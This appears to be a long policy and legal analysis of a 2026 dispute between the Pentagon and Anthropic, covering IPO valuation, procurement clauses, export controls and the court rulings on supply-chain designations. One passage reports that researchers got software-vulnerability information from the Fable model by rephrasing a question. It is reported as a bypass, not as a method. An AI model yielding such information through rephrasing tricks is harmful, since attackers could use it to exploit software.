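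| Date in 2026 | New money for Anthropic | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Value divided by revenue | State of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | Talks under way |
| 28 May | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 | Injunction in California, Section 4713 designation in force |
| 18 November | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | About 22 | Section 4713 designation upheld, rehearing requested |

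If political risk lowered the share price in the November sale by just 10%, Anthropic raised about $12 billion less than it otherwise would have for the same number of shares, more than twice the shortfall in the February example. No one can tell from the sale whether the price included such a discount. Demand was strong at $83 a share, but without the dispute it might have been even stronger at $92.

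By then the company also depended less on its next round than Rao had said in March. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, not counting the proceeds of the share sale. With that much cash, a developer can keep operating for a long time while investors are nervous. However, the company's computing commitments are several times larger than its cash, so it will need either much more revenue or more outside money in later years.

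Readers of the prospectus may also misinterpret Anthropic's losses. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it because of a one-off charge. Mowshowitz explains that about $80 billion of losses arose because Anthropic's shares became more valuable. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules required it to record their rising value as a loss. That $80 billion therefore reflects investors' demand for the shares, not lost customers.

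### What share prices can now reveal

Anthropic's share price has fluctuated widely since the IPO. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and reached almost $115, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), before closing that day at just over $97. Five days later they dropped to about $76, below the offer price. In early December they were close to $120, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

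None of these movements is obviously connected to the Pentagon. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for the fall of 24 November. Ives, who in March had spoken of a nightmare, now said only that the stock was "bumpy" while investors added risk elsewhere. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described the company as a widely used proxy for AI investment, so its shares move with opinion of the whole industry.

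A public share price makes a better test possible. Economists often measure the effect of news by comparing a company's share price just before and just after it, then subtracting the change in similar companies' share prices. They could do this when the D.C. Circuit decides whether to rehear the case. Suppose the court agrees to, and Anthropic's shares rise by 3% within the hour while other AI shares stay level. If the decision raised investors' estimate of Anthropic's chance of winning from 30% to 60%, then those 30 percentage points are worth 3% of the company's value. The whole designation would then be reducing that value by about 10%.

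Such an estimate would be rough, because nobody directly observes the odds investors assign to a decision, and a decision that everyone expected would not move the price. It would also cover only the Section 4713 designation, which is narrower than the measures that frightened customers in March. But it would separate the effect of the dispute from that of revenue growth, which comparing funding rounds cannot do.

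### Evidence from ordinary contractors

Economists have studied how government contracts affect the finances of smaller or more conventional companies. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) compared small firms that scored just high enough to win a US Air Force research award with firms that just missed, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. In competitions that let firms propose any technology, winning raised the chance of later venture capital investment by about five percentage points, more than half the average rate among applicants. Awards for technologies that the Air Force had specified in advance had no measurable effect.

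The initial awards in the open competitions were only around $50,000, too little to explain the result by themselves. Investors were probably responding to the prospect of larger military contracts, or to the Air Force's judgment that the technology was useful. By the same logic, an exclusion could deter investors from backing a small firm even if it canceled very little business. Investors in Anthropic needed the government's opinion less, because they could judge the company by its billions of dollars in sales to private companies. Losing an official endorsement may also affect investors differently from gaining one, and the study measured only the effect of gaining one.

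In *Can Government Demand Stimulate Private Investment?*, Hebous and Zimmermann (2019) matched federal contracts with the accounts of larger US firms. They found that an additional dollar of federal purchases raised a firm's capital investment by 7 to 11 cents. The effect was stronger among firms that had difficulty raising money and close to zero among the others, which suggests that contracts help mainly by making it easier to borrow.

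The estimate implies that losing the $150 million of Pentagon revenue that Ramasamy expected Anthropic to lose would reduce its investment by about $10 million to $17 million a year, less than Anthropic pays SpaceX every half-day. Even this may be too high, because the estimate is an average across firms, and a company that can raise $65 billion in one round has little difficulty finding money. But the estimate covers only the direct effect of government purchases. It does not include the effect of being officially labeled a security risk, which does not normally happen when a firm loses a contract.

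Campello and Gao (2017), in *Customer Concentration and Loan Contract Terms*, found that banks charge higher interest, set more conditions and lend for shorter periods when a supplier depends on a few large customers. They studied corporate customers, and lenders may treat a government that reliably pays its bills differently. In Anthropic's case, though, banks should worry about its reliance on Amazon and Google, not its small Pentagon contract.

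All three studies apply better to a young defense-technology company than to a frontier AI developer. If such a company earns 60% of its revenue from the Pentagon, an exclusion removes most of its income, its best evidence that the product works and its main argument for a bank loan. If it has six months of cash, it cannot wait for a court ruling. A restriction that Anthropic's investors could disregard might therefore bankrupt a smaller developer.

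## Choosing between contract conditions, exclusion and regulation

An official who wants a developer to behave differently can write conditions into a contract, refuse to buy from the developer, or regulate it. The choice depends largely on whether the model has to change for everyone or only for the government. A developer can often satisfy a contract by giving the government its own version or settings, without changing the product for anyone else. That is enough if the official wants Claude to stop refusing military questions, but not if the official wants every new model tested for its ability to help hackers.

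### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's January memorandum (Department of War, 2026) set an early July deadline for adding the "any lawful use" term to Pentagon contracts. It required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" but did not contain the clause. According to a law-firm note on LexBlog, the contract language was not yet public.

The closest published wording comes from GSA's civilian draft of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the draft, contractors would have licensed their AI systems to the government "for any lawful Government purpose", and the systems could not have refused requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". But suppliers would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its answers.

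That exception matters because a developer can restrict a model in several ways. A usage policy is only a promise from the customer, and the license would have overridden it. Filters are separate programs that check prompts and answers, and Gibson Dunn (2026) noted that the draft would have limited those too. Refusals learned in training would have stayed, so the clause would not have removed Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention if they came from its training. A buyer who wants such refusals removed has to negotiate for a specially trained version, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.

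An agency can check compliance by giving the model lawful tasks and recording what it refuses. But it may not be able to tell whether a filter or the model's training caused a refusal, and the March draft prohibited only refusals caused by filters. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), from the law firm Jenner & Block, advises contractors to keep their own record of refusals as evidence of technical limits. Developers can set policies and filters separately for each customer, so the contract term need not affect their other customers.

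In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) added a related condition for military and intelligence agencies. They must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. An agency can verify this more easily than most conditions by running the model on its own network and confirming that the supplier has no access. The Pentagon already had this arrangement for Claude.

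The memorandum also requires these agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. A developer that keeps rejecting the government's conditions could therefore lose its national security business through ordinary contract terminations, even if the government never finds that it is a supply-chain risk.

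Some of the Pentagon's conditions are also hard to meet together. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". But the Pentagon told a court that it feared a developer might hide its own values in an update, and testing for that takes time. An official who wants both has to fund testing that can finish within those 30 days.

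### Political neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that lets agencies buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first requires models to answer truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires them to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not favor "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

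The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing instructions that December. Agencies must ask suppliers for a usage policy, a summary of the model and its limits, guidance for users, and a way for users to report objectionable answers. They can ask for more, such as details of training and testing, but should avoid demanding the model's weights. In principle, a developer can meet much of this by disclosing what it already does.

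Testing for neutrality is harder. GSA's drafts let the government run automated tests against its own benchmarks. Under the June version, as Pullin and colleagues explain, the government had to reveal those benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for action against the contractor. A developer that cannot see the benchmarks cannot know beforehand whether it complies. The correct answers may also change with the administration, since officials might disagree about whether a paragraph on climate policy is science or ideology.

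A developer can make its government version more cautious through a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. But the order also covers judgments a model acquires during training. Training a separate model for one customer costs far more than writing a separate prompt, so a strict neutrality rule could change the model that everyone uses. Hegseth's memorandum similarly rules out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers.

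### Data and portability

OMB's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI covers civilian uses but not national security systems. Contracts under it must bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. They must also protect the agency from becoming dependent on one supplier, for instance by letting the agency take its data elsewhere.

GSA's March draft would have required contractors to let agencies export their conversations and documents in an open format, and to delete the government's data when the contract ended. Contractors would also have had to make a reasonable effort to offer 30 days' access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one.

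An agency can test a data export by loading the files into a rival's system. It can't easily prove that nobody trained a model on its prompts, so it relies on access logs, written certifications and the supplier's fear of getting caught. Developers can usually comply by storing government data separately, without changing anything for other customers. Contracts suit both aims well because the government is protecting its own information and bargaining power.

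### The civilian clause

GSA combined many of these terms in a single clause for civilian purchases and published three versions of it in 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final text is a class deviation, a departure from the agency's usual rules that applies as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. It took effect on 19 October. GSA planned to add it to its main purchasing schedule on 6 November, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

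| Subject | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI used to perform a contract | Language models that process government data, with some exceptions | Language models the government is buying, but not a contractor's internal tools unless the contracting officer says so |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
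| Suspension of the model | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's share of removal costs after a termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no limit | Reasonable costs up to a preset limit, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractor must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down for fully open models |

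The June draft dropped the license for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explained that the draft would let the government use a model only for the work described in the contract. Will's account of the changes after June does not mention the license being restored. "Any lawful use" therefore appears to be a Pentagon term rather than a government-wide one.

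The final version also softened the neutrality rule. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar, responded "Hallelujah" and said the earlier requirement was unworkable "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less relieved, because the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". She did not know what the phrase meant and feared it could become a pretext for rejecting companies over content that officials dislike.

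A more basic weakness is that the clause may not bind the developer, because when an agency buys through a reseller or a cloud company, that company signs the contract. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the firm would have had to vouch for the developer of the model inside its tool, although it had only a standard online agreement with that developer and no power to negotiate.

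GSA ultimately decided to pass the terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued for this, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This limit is fairer to small firms and to developers of open models. But if an agency uses a model through a cloud company and the developer never handles the data, the clause may bind only the cloud company, which must then make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model that the developer has already trained. An official who wants to influence the developer needs a direct contract with it, or a clause that requires the seller to obtain the developer's written agreement.

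The clause is better suited to protecting information. It covers records that reveal how the government works, even if they do so only in combination. If an agency suddenly asks a model hundreds of questions about one foreign port, the pattern may be more sensitive than any single question. Tillipman had proposed a similar test at a public session in July.

### Conditions aimed at safety

Other governments have used purchasing to make AI safer or more accountable. California's March 2024 guidelines require bidders to disclose generative AI in what they sell to the state. A department's chief information officer must assess the risk before buying. The supplier must describe the system on a form, and the state can check that description against its own tests. These requirements improve the state's decisions, but a developer can comply without changing its model.

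The European Commission supports model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025. A full version covers high-risk systems and a lighter version covers the rest. The full version requires suppliers to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and cooperate with audits. Buyers can check suppliers much better through audits than through forms. However, the clauses are voluntary and apply to finished systems, such as a program for sorting benefit claims. The company that signs is often not the developer of the underlying model.

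US Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis introduced the PREPARED for AI Act in 2024. The bill, which did not become law, would have made agencies assess the risks of AI before buying it and require suppliers to report serious incidents.

More demanding proposals would make a developer's general conduct a condition of sale. For example, an agency could buy only from developers that publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can check that a framework exists, but checking that the company follows it requires access to internal records. A clause requiring only publication would therefore mostly reward developers for something they already do.

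Outside testing asks more of the developer. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the National Security Agency to set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before their public release. A purchasing rule could make that review compulsory for suppliers with wording like this, which is invented:

> The Government will not buy a model unless its developer gave the reviewing agency access at least 30 days before releasing the model to any customer.

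The last three words extend the condition to "any customer", so the public also benefits from the review. If the clause instead read "before delivering the model to the Government", the developer could release an untested model to the public and submit it for review later. Compliance is also easy to prove, since the reviewing agency knows when it received access. However, the clause requires only that the review take place, so a developer could ignore the results unless the contract also defined what counts as a failure.

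Developers may decline such a clause. The Pentagon business that Anthropic expected to lose was worth about $150 million a year. If accepting a condition had reduced the company's sales to all customers by 1%, it would have lost $170 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. On those figures, a company weighing only the contract against the lost sales would give up the contract. A buyer has more bargaining power if the developer fears that refusing would hurt its other business, or if the developer gets most of its revenue from government.

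### The June export restrictions

A regulator can restrict a developer whether or not the government buys from it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, which led the company to disable both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of its kind.

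The government was concerned about a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, relayed reports that Amazon researchers had obtained information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing a question, and had taken the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the problem minor and said rival models could produce the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for a model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, said the usual remedy was to tell the developer and let it fix the flaw.

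The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic then brought the models back with a new classifier meant to block attempts to exploit software (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The product had changed for every customer within 18 days. Anthropic might have added the classifier anyway after a private warning, in which case the order mainly added pressure and disruption.

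The order had a far wider reach than any purchasing condition, but it was imprecise. Although it applied only to foreigners, Anthropic said it could not comply without cutting off Americans too. Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026). Six days before the order, the White House had told national security agencies to make sure no supplier could switch off their AI. The government's own order would have cut off any agency using either model through Amazon's ordinary service.

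Anthropic said it had received no detailed written explanation, and Wysopal complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials reached the decision. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt new releases. That may be an exaggeration, but every advanced model has some weakness that a determined user can find. A regulator therefore has to say how serious a weakness must be before it will act, so that developers know what to fix. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that similar orders could come again, Business Standard reported.

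### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, against Anthropic. The law's main power lets the president require a company to accept certain orders and fill them before other customers' orders. This power is simplest to apply when the government wants more of a product the company already sells, such as steel or ventilators.

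The Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions, which would have been harder to obtain through a priority order. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms, since it had never sold a model without usage restrictions. The Pentagon could have replied that it was ordering a product it already had and that national security outweighed the seller's terms. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so the question never reached a court.

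The Act also allows the government to demand information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden used that power in an order that made developers report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models, whether or not they sold to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Comparing the options

The table separates new laws from powers that officials already hold, because these differ from each other as much as either differs from purchasing.

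| | Contract condition | Exclusion | Existing regulatory power | New law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks to months | Days to months | Days | Often years |
| Reach | What the government buys, unless the clause covers the developer's wider conduct | Government purchases, plus spillover | Potentially every customer | Every developer the law names |
| Democratic control | Varies from public comment to private negotiation | Little before the decision | Legislators grant the power but have no vote on each use | Legislators vote on the rule |
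| Durability | Until the contract ends or the policy changes | Until officials or courts lift it | Until officials withdraw the order | Until repeal |
| Proof of compliance | Tests, records and audits that the contract allows | Purchases stop, which does not show that the developer changed | Official review and penalties | Reports, inspections and penalties |

Exclusion is a poor way to change a developer's conduct. It protects the government from a product it distrusts, which may be reason enough to use it. But once the government stops buying, it has no contract under which it can test the model, and the developer no longer has to satisfy it as a customer. Exclusion puts pressure on a developer mainly while it is still a threat, or if officials say exactly what the developer must do to return. The threat also strengthens ordinary contract conditions, because a developer that breaks them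 risks spillover as well as the loss of the contract.

Contract conditions can take longer to impose than export controls. GSA took more than seven months to go from its first draft to a clause in force, while the Commerce Department stopped two models in a day with an export order. The delay had benefits, since GSA removed several of the terms that contractors had criticized most. Outsiders had no similar chance to point out that the export order would cut off Americans too.

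Rules that depend on the president's preferences can also disappear quickly. NSPM-11 replaced a national security memorandum on AI from the Biden administration, and OMB's April 2025 purchasing memorandum replaced one that was about six months old. A developer that expects a condition to last only until the next election has little reason to redesign its model to meet it, and would more likely add a setting it can switch off.

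Legislation is slower, but it can bind developers that never sell to government. It can also fund staff with the technical expertise to investigate them, which few contracting officers have. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, takes effect in January 2027. Crowell & Moring reported that in November 2026 the state's attorney general set up a unit with technical expertise to enforce this and other AI laws.

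### The argument over making rules by contract

In *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021), law professor David Rubenstein argued for using the government's purchasing power because the government must decide what AI it can responsibly use anyway, and its requirements can influence the wider market before Congress acts. In *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* (2021), Cary Coglianese and Erik Lampmann added that contracts can overcome trade secrecy, because a company that resists publishing how its system works may still agree to show a paying customer.

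Rubenstein wrote before frontier developers had billions of dollars in private sales, so his argument about the market is weaker for them. Coglianese and Lampmann's argument has held up better, because a customer can bargain for access to records and models even when it supplies little of the seller's revenue.

The main danger, which Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger identified in *Procurement as Policy* (2019), is that agencies make policy through purchases without the public debate that a regulation would get. When an agency buys a system that learns from data, it also buys the policy choices inside it, such as which errors matter most, and agencies tend to treat these choices as technical details. Mulligan and Bamberger favored more open and expert deliberation within agencies, not an end to buying such systems.

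The "any lawful use" term is a clear example of this concern. The Pentagon used a memorandum and private negotiation to settle whether a private company may refuse to support legal but controversial surveillance. Michael's principle that suppliers should not add their own prohibitions to the law is a good argument against letting Anthropic decide, but a weaker one for letting the Pentagon decide alone. Congress could write the limits into law, and both sides would have to follow them.

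Another risk of vague conditions is that officials can enforce them selectively. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, thought GSA's final clause was much better than its drafts, but warned that its wording on objectivity left some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The government can now suspend a model at any time, so it could apply such pressure without first proving that the model is biased.

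Suppliers object on more commercial grounds, arguing that every special condition gives them a reason to stay out of the government market. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all had serious problems with the June draft. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it. Even after the final changes, Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of the clause could discourage technology companies from selling to government.

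GSA has at least shown that a purchasing rule can be debated in public. It took comments on two drafts, received more than 75 in the second round, and says a formal rulemaking with another comment period will follow. It has set no date for the rulemaking, and until then contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts.

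## Testing whether a restriction is lawful

A developer that considers a restriction unlawful can ask a court to set it aside. A lawyer would test the restriction in roughly this order:

1. Does a law give the official the power to impose it?
2. Did the official make the findings and give the notice that the law requires?
3. Did the developer get the hearing that the Constitution guarantees?
4. Was the government punishing the developer for its speech?
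5. Was the government buying something, or was it regulating conduct?

Judges test a restriction against statutes first because they try to avoid constitutional questions they don't need to answer. The developer has to win on only one test for a court to declare the restriction unlawful, but the restriction may stay in place if the developer wins only on procedure.

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that steel companies had no right to sue over minimum wages that the Labor Department had set for firms selling to the government. It reasoned that the government, like a private buyer, may choose its suppliers and its terms. Congress has since limited that freedom with procurement laws that companies can enforce in court. To challenge a restriction, a developer therefore has to show that the government broke a specific rule, not just that it chose badly.

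### Statutory power

Hegseth's contractor ban failed the first test. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported it and argued that the post announcing it had no legal effect, because Hegseth could not have meant to exceed his powers. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in the August ruling. She reasoned that if lack of authority made an order unreviewable, nobody could challenge officials for exceeding their authority.

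The two designations were harder to judge because the government based each on a statute. Section 3252 covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Judge Lin concluded that Congress meant covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The government argued that the company's hostile public statements, together with one executive's question about a military operation, raised the risk that it would turn to sabotage. She found no evidence for that inference. Many of the military's software suppliers could hide something in an update, and the definition would limit nothing if merely being hard to trust made a supplier an adversary.

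Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion of 25 September, which Judge Neomi Rao joined (Clearinghouse case documents). Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the judges held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Their evidence was that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had blocked government users more than once, and that the dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

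The majority also quoted Anthropic's descriptions of how it trains Claude. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had explained that Claude learns to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom". Anthropic presents this training as a safety measure, but the majority treated it as evidence that the company had shaped what the military's tool would or would not do.

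"Manipulate" can mean simply to control something, or to control it by unfair means. In Section 4713 it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it, which favors Anthropic. But Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item, which suggests that the others don't require malice. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind.

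The majority's definition could cover every frontier developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The statute's main remaining limit would be the required finding that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not be enough. That limit may be weak in practice. Bloomberg Government reported that at the May hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

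Judge Henderson dissented over the definition. Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" it, but the summary almost certainly omits a "not", because the majority held that Anthropic did. If she is right, the exclusion fails the first test and the court need not decide the constitutional claims. Republican presidents appointed all three judges (George H. W. Bush chose Henderson, and Trump chose the other two), so the panel did not split by party. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, reported that both sides faced hard questions in May about a "relatively untested statute".

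### Findings, notice and reasons

Both laws require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judge Lin found that the finding for the Section 3252 designation was only boilerplate. Hegseth had sent six identical letters to committees of Congress, and none discussed an alternative. The obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to remove Claude using its ordinary contract powers, and Anthropic had offered to help. Government lawyers replied that those powers would not address Anthropic as a subcontractor. But Michael had not given that reason in his memorandum, and a court normally judges an agency by the reasons it had when it acted.

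The Pentagon's own regulation also required a different official to write the risk assessment. Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over AI assessments after a reorganization, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

A court can uphold a restriction despite such mistakes if they were harmless. Judge Lin applied a strict version of this rule, under which a mistake is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the decision. She could not rule out that Hegseth would have changed his mind with better information. The D.C. Circuit majority was more lenient about Section 4713 and treated the lack of advance notice as harmless.

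Advance notice would have let Anthropic correct a mistake before the decision. Michael had warned in a memorandum that the company could disable Claude during combat, and the government dropped that claim once Anthropic explained how the model works. The majority's view does have some support, because Anthropic had known about the disputed term for months and had already made its case to Hegseth in person. But that case was about the contract, not about whether Anthropic could sabotage Claude. The Pentagon also reconsidered the designation later and refused to withdraw it, as MLex reported in June. That reconsideration is weaker evidence because Hegseth had already announced that his decision was "final".

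A court also asks whether an agency's stated reasons are its real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's explanation was contrived. Judge Lin relied on that case. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had ordered the designation, and the government's account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. The government cited a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court allowed an official to reconsider a policy with a preference already in mind, but that official had taken six weeks.

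### Due process

The Constitution's guarantee of due process protects a company only if the government takes away something the law recognizes. Damage to reputation is not enough by itself. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the company must also show that the government took away a legal right or benefit. The classic example is *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), about a law that let officials post notices in shops naming "excessive" drinkers and barred those shops from selling them alcohol.

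Judge Lin found both elements. Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a danger to national security, and the company had lost the right to compete for federal work. She considered the label damaging in itself, regardless of how much Anthropic had earned since.

A company that passes this test must normally get notice and a chance to respond before the government acts. The government can act first in an emergency, for example to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Judge Lin found no emergency in Anthropic's case. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use, and the Pentagon controlled when it would install a new one.

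The D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite conclusion about the Section 4713 exclusion, holding that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair chance to contest it. Anthropic disputes this. According to its court brief (Anthropic, 2026), the company received the determination itself 15 days after the notice.

The majority's ruling is also hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's own decision five weeks earlier, on 18 August, in the case of Hesai. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company". As Judge Lin described the decision, the Pentagon needed a specific reason for urgency before it could skip advance notice, and a general appeal to national security was not enough. Section 4713 may distinguish the two cases, because it expressly allows delayed notice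 in urgent cases. But a statute cannot authorize a procedure that the Constitution forbids, so delaying notice under Section 4713 still requires real urgency.

Hesai won, but the court left the label in place while the Pentagon redid the decision with a fairer procedure. A developer that wins only because it received inadequate notice could likewise remain excluded for months and then lose after a proper hearing. By contrast, Judge Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation completely because she found that it also violated the substance of the law.

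### Free speech

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and publicly criticized the county board, which then ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation. A court must still weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. The Court did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

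Judge Lin thought Anthropic's case went beyond *Umbehr* because a permanent government-wide bar combined with a contractor ban is an exercise of sovereign power, whereas ending a contract is something a customer does. She therefore used the ordinary retaliation test, which is harder for the government, and added that Anthropic would also win under the test more lenient to the government.

Under the ordinary test, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Judge Lin found plenty of evidence of motive. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum complained that the company had "opted to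 publicly spat" with the Pentagon. The government also announced the punishment on social media before the paperwork existed, which she thought made little sense except as a way to make a public example of the company.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the "any lawful use" term without speaking publicly. Judge Lin rejected this for several reasons, some stronger than others. She noted that the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years while praising the company, which is good evidence that the restrictions alone did not make it distrust Anthropic. She also took the government's fear of a secretly altered model as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the term. This is less convincing, because Hegseth had said on 24 February that the designation would follow if Anthropic did not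 accept, which at least implied that acceptance would prevent it.

The ultimatum is the best evidence for the D.C. Circuit majority's holding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The majority rejected the claim that the real cause was the company's support for more AI regulation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) presents this finding about the cause as the central point of the speech ruling.

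The two courts disagreed partly because they considered different speech. Anthropic had supported AI regulation for years without being excluded, so if that is the relevant speech, its refusal of the contract term looks like the cause. Judge Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon in early 2026, which peaked on 26 February, the day before the punishment. But Amodei refused the term and explained his objections in the same statement, so the timing can't show which of the two provoked Hegseth. The breadth and language of the response are better evidence. A customer who only wanted a contract term would have little reason to forbid a company like Boeing from selling Anthropic anything.

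At the hearing before Judge Lin, the government's lawyer would not say whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. On appeal, the government would probably rely on a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an executive order against federal employee unions despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. Judge Lin distinguished that case because the hostile language about Anthropic was in the orders themselves.

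Officials can also punish a speaker through other companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue, holding that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing speech. Judge Lin cited *Vullo* against the argument that a dispute about business dealings cannot involve speech. The case could also matter if, as Krishna Rao reported, the Pentagon privately contacted companies about their use of Claude. A developer could challenge such pressure even without a written order, but it would have to prove that officials threatened the companies. Merely asking which models the companies used, or trying to persuade them to switch, would not break this rule.

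### Buying or regulating

A government can also exceed its powers by using purchases to enforce rules that have little to do with what it is buying. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had violated federal labor law three times within five years. The Supreme Court struck down this policy in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986). The policy punished labor violations, which Congress had left to a federal agency to address, and was unrelated to the quality or price of the goods.

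*Gould* concerned a state, so it does not directly limit the federal government. But in 1996 the D.C. Circuit applied the same reasoning to President Clinton, who had tried to stop the government from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The court held that he was regulating labor relations in a way that conflicted with federal labor law. A developer making this argument would have to find a federal law that the purchasing condition conflicts with.

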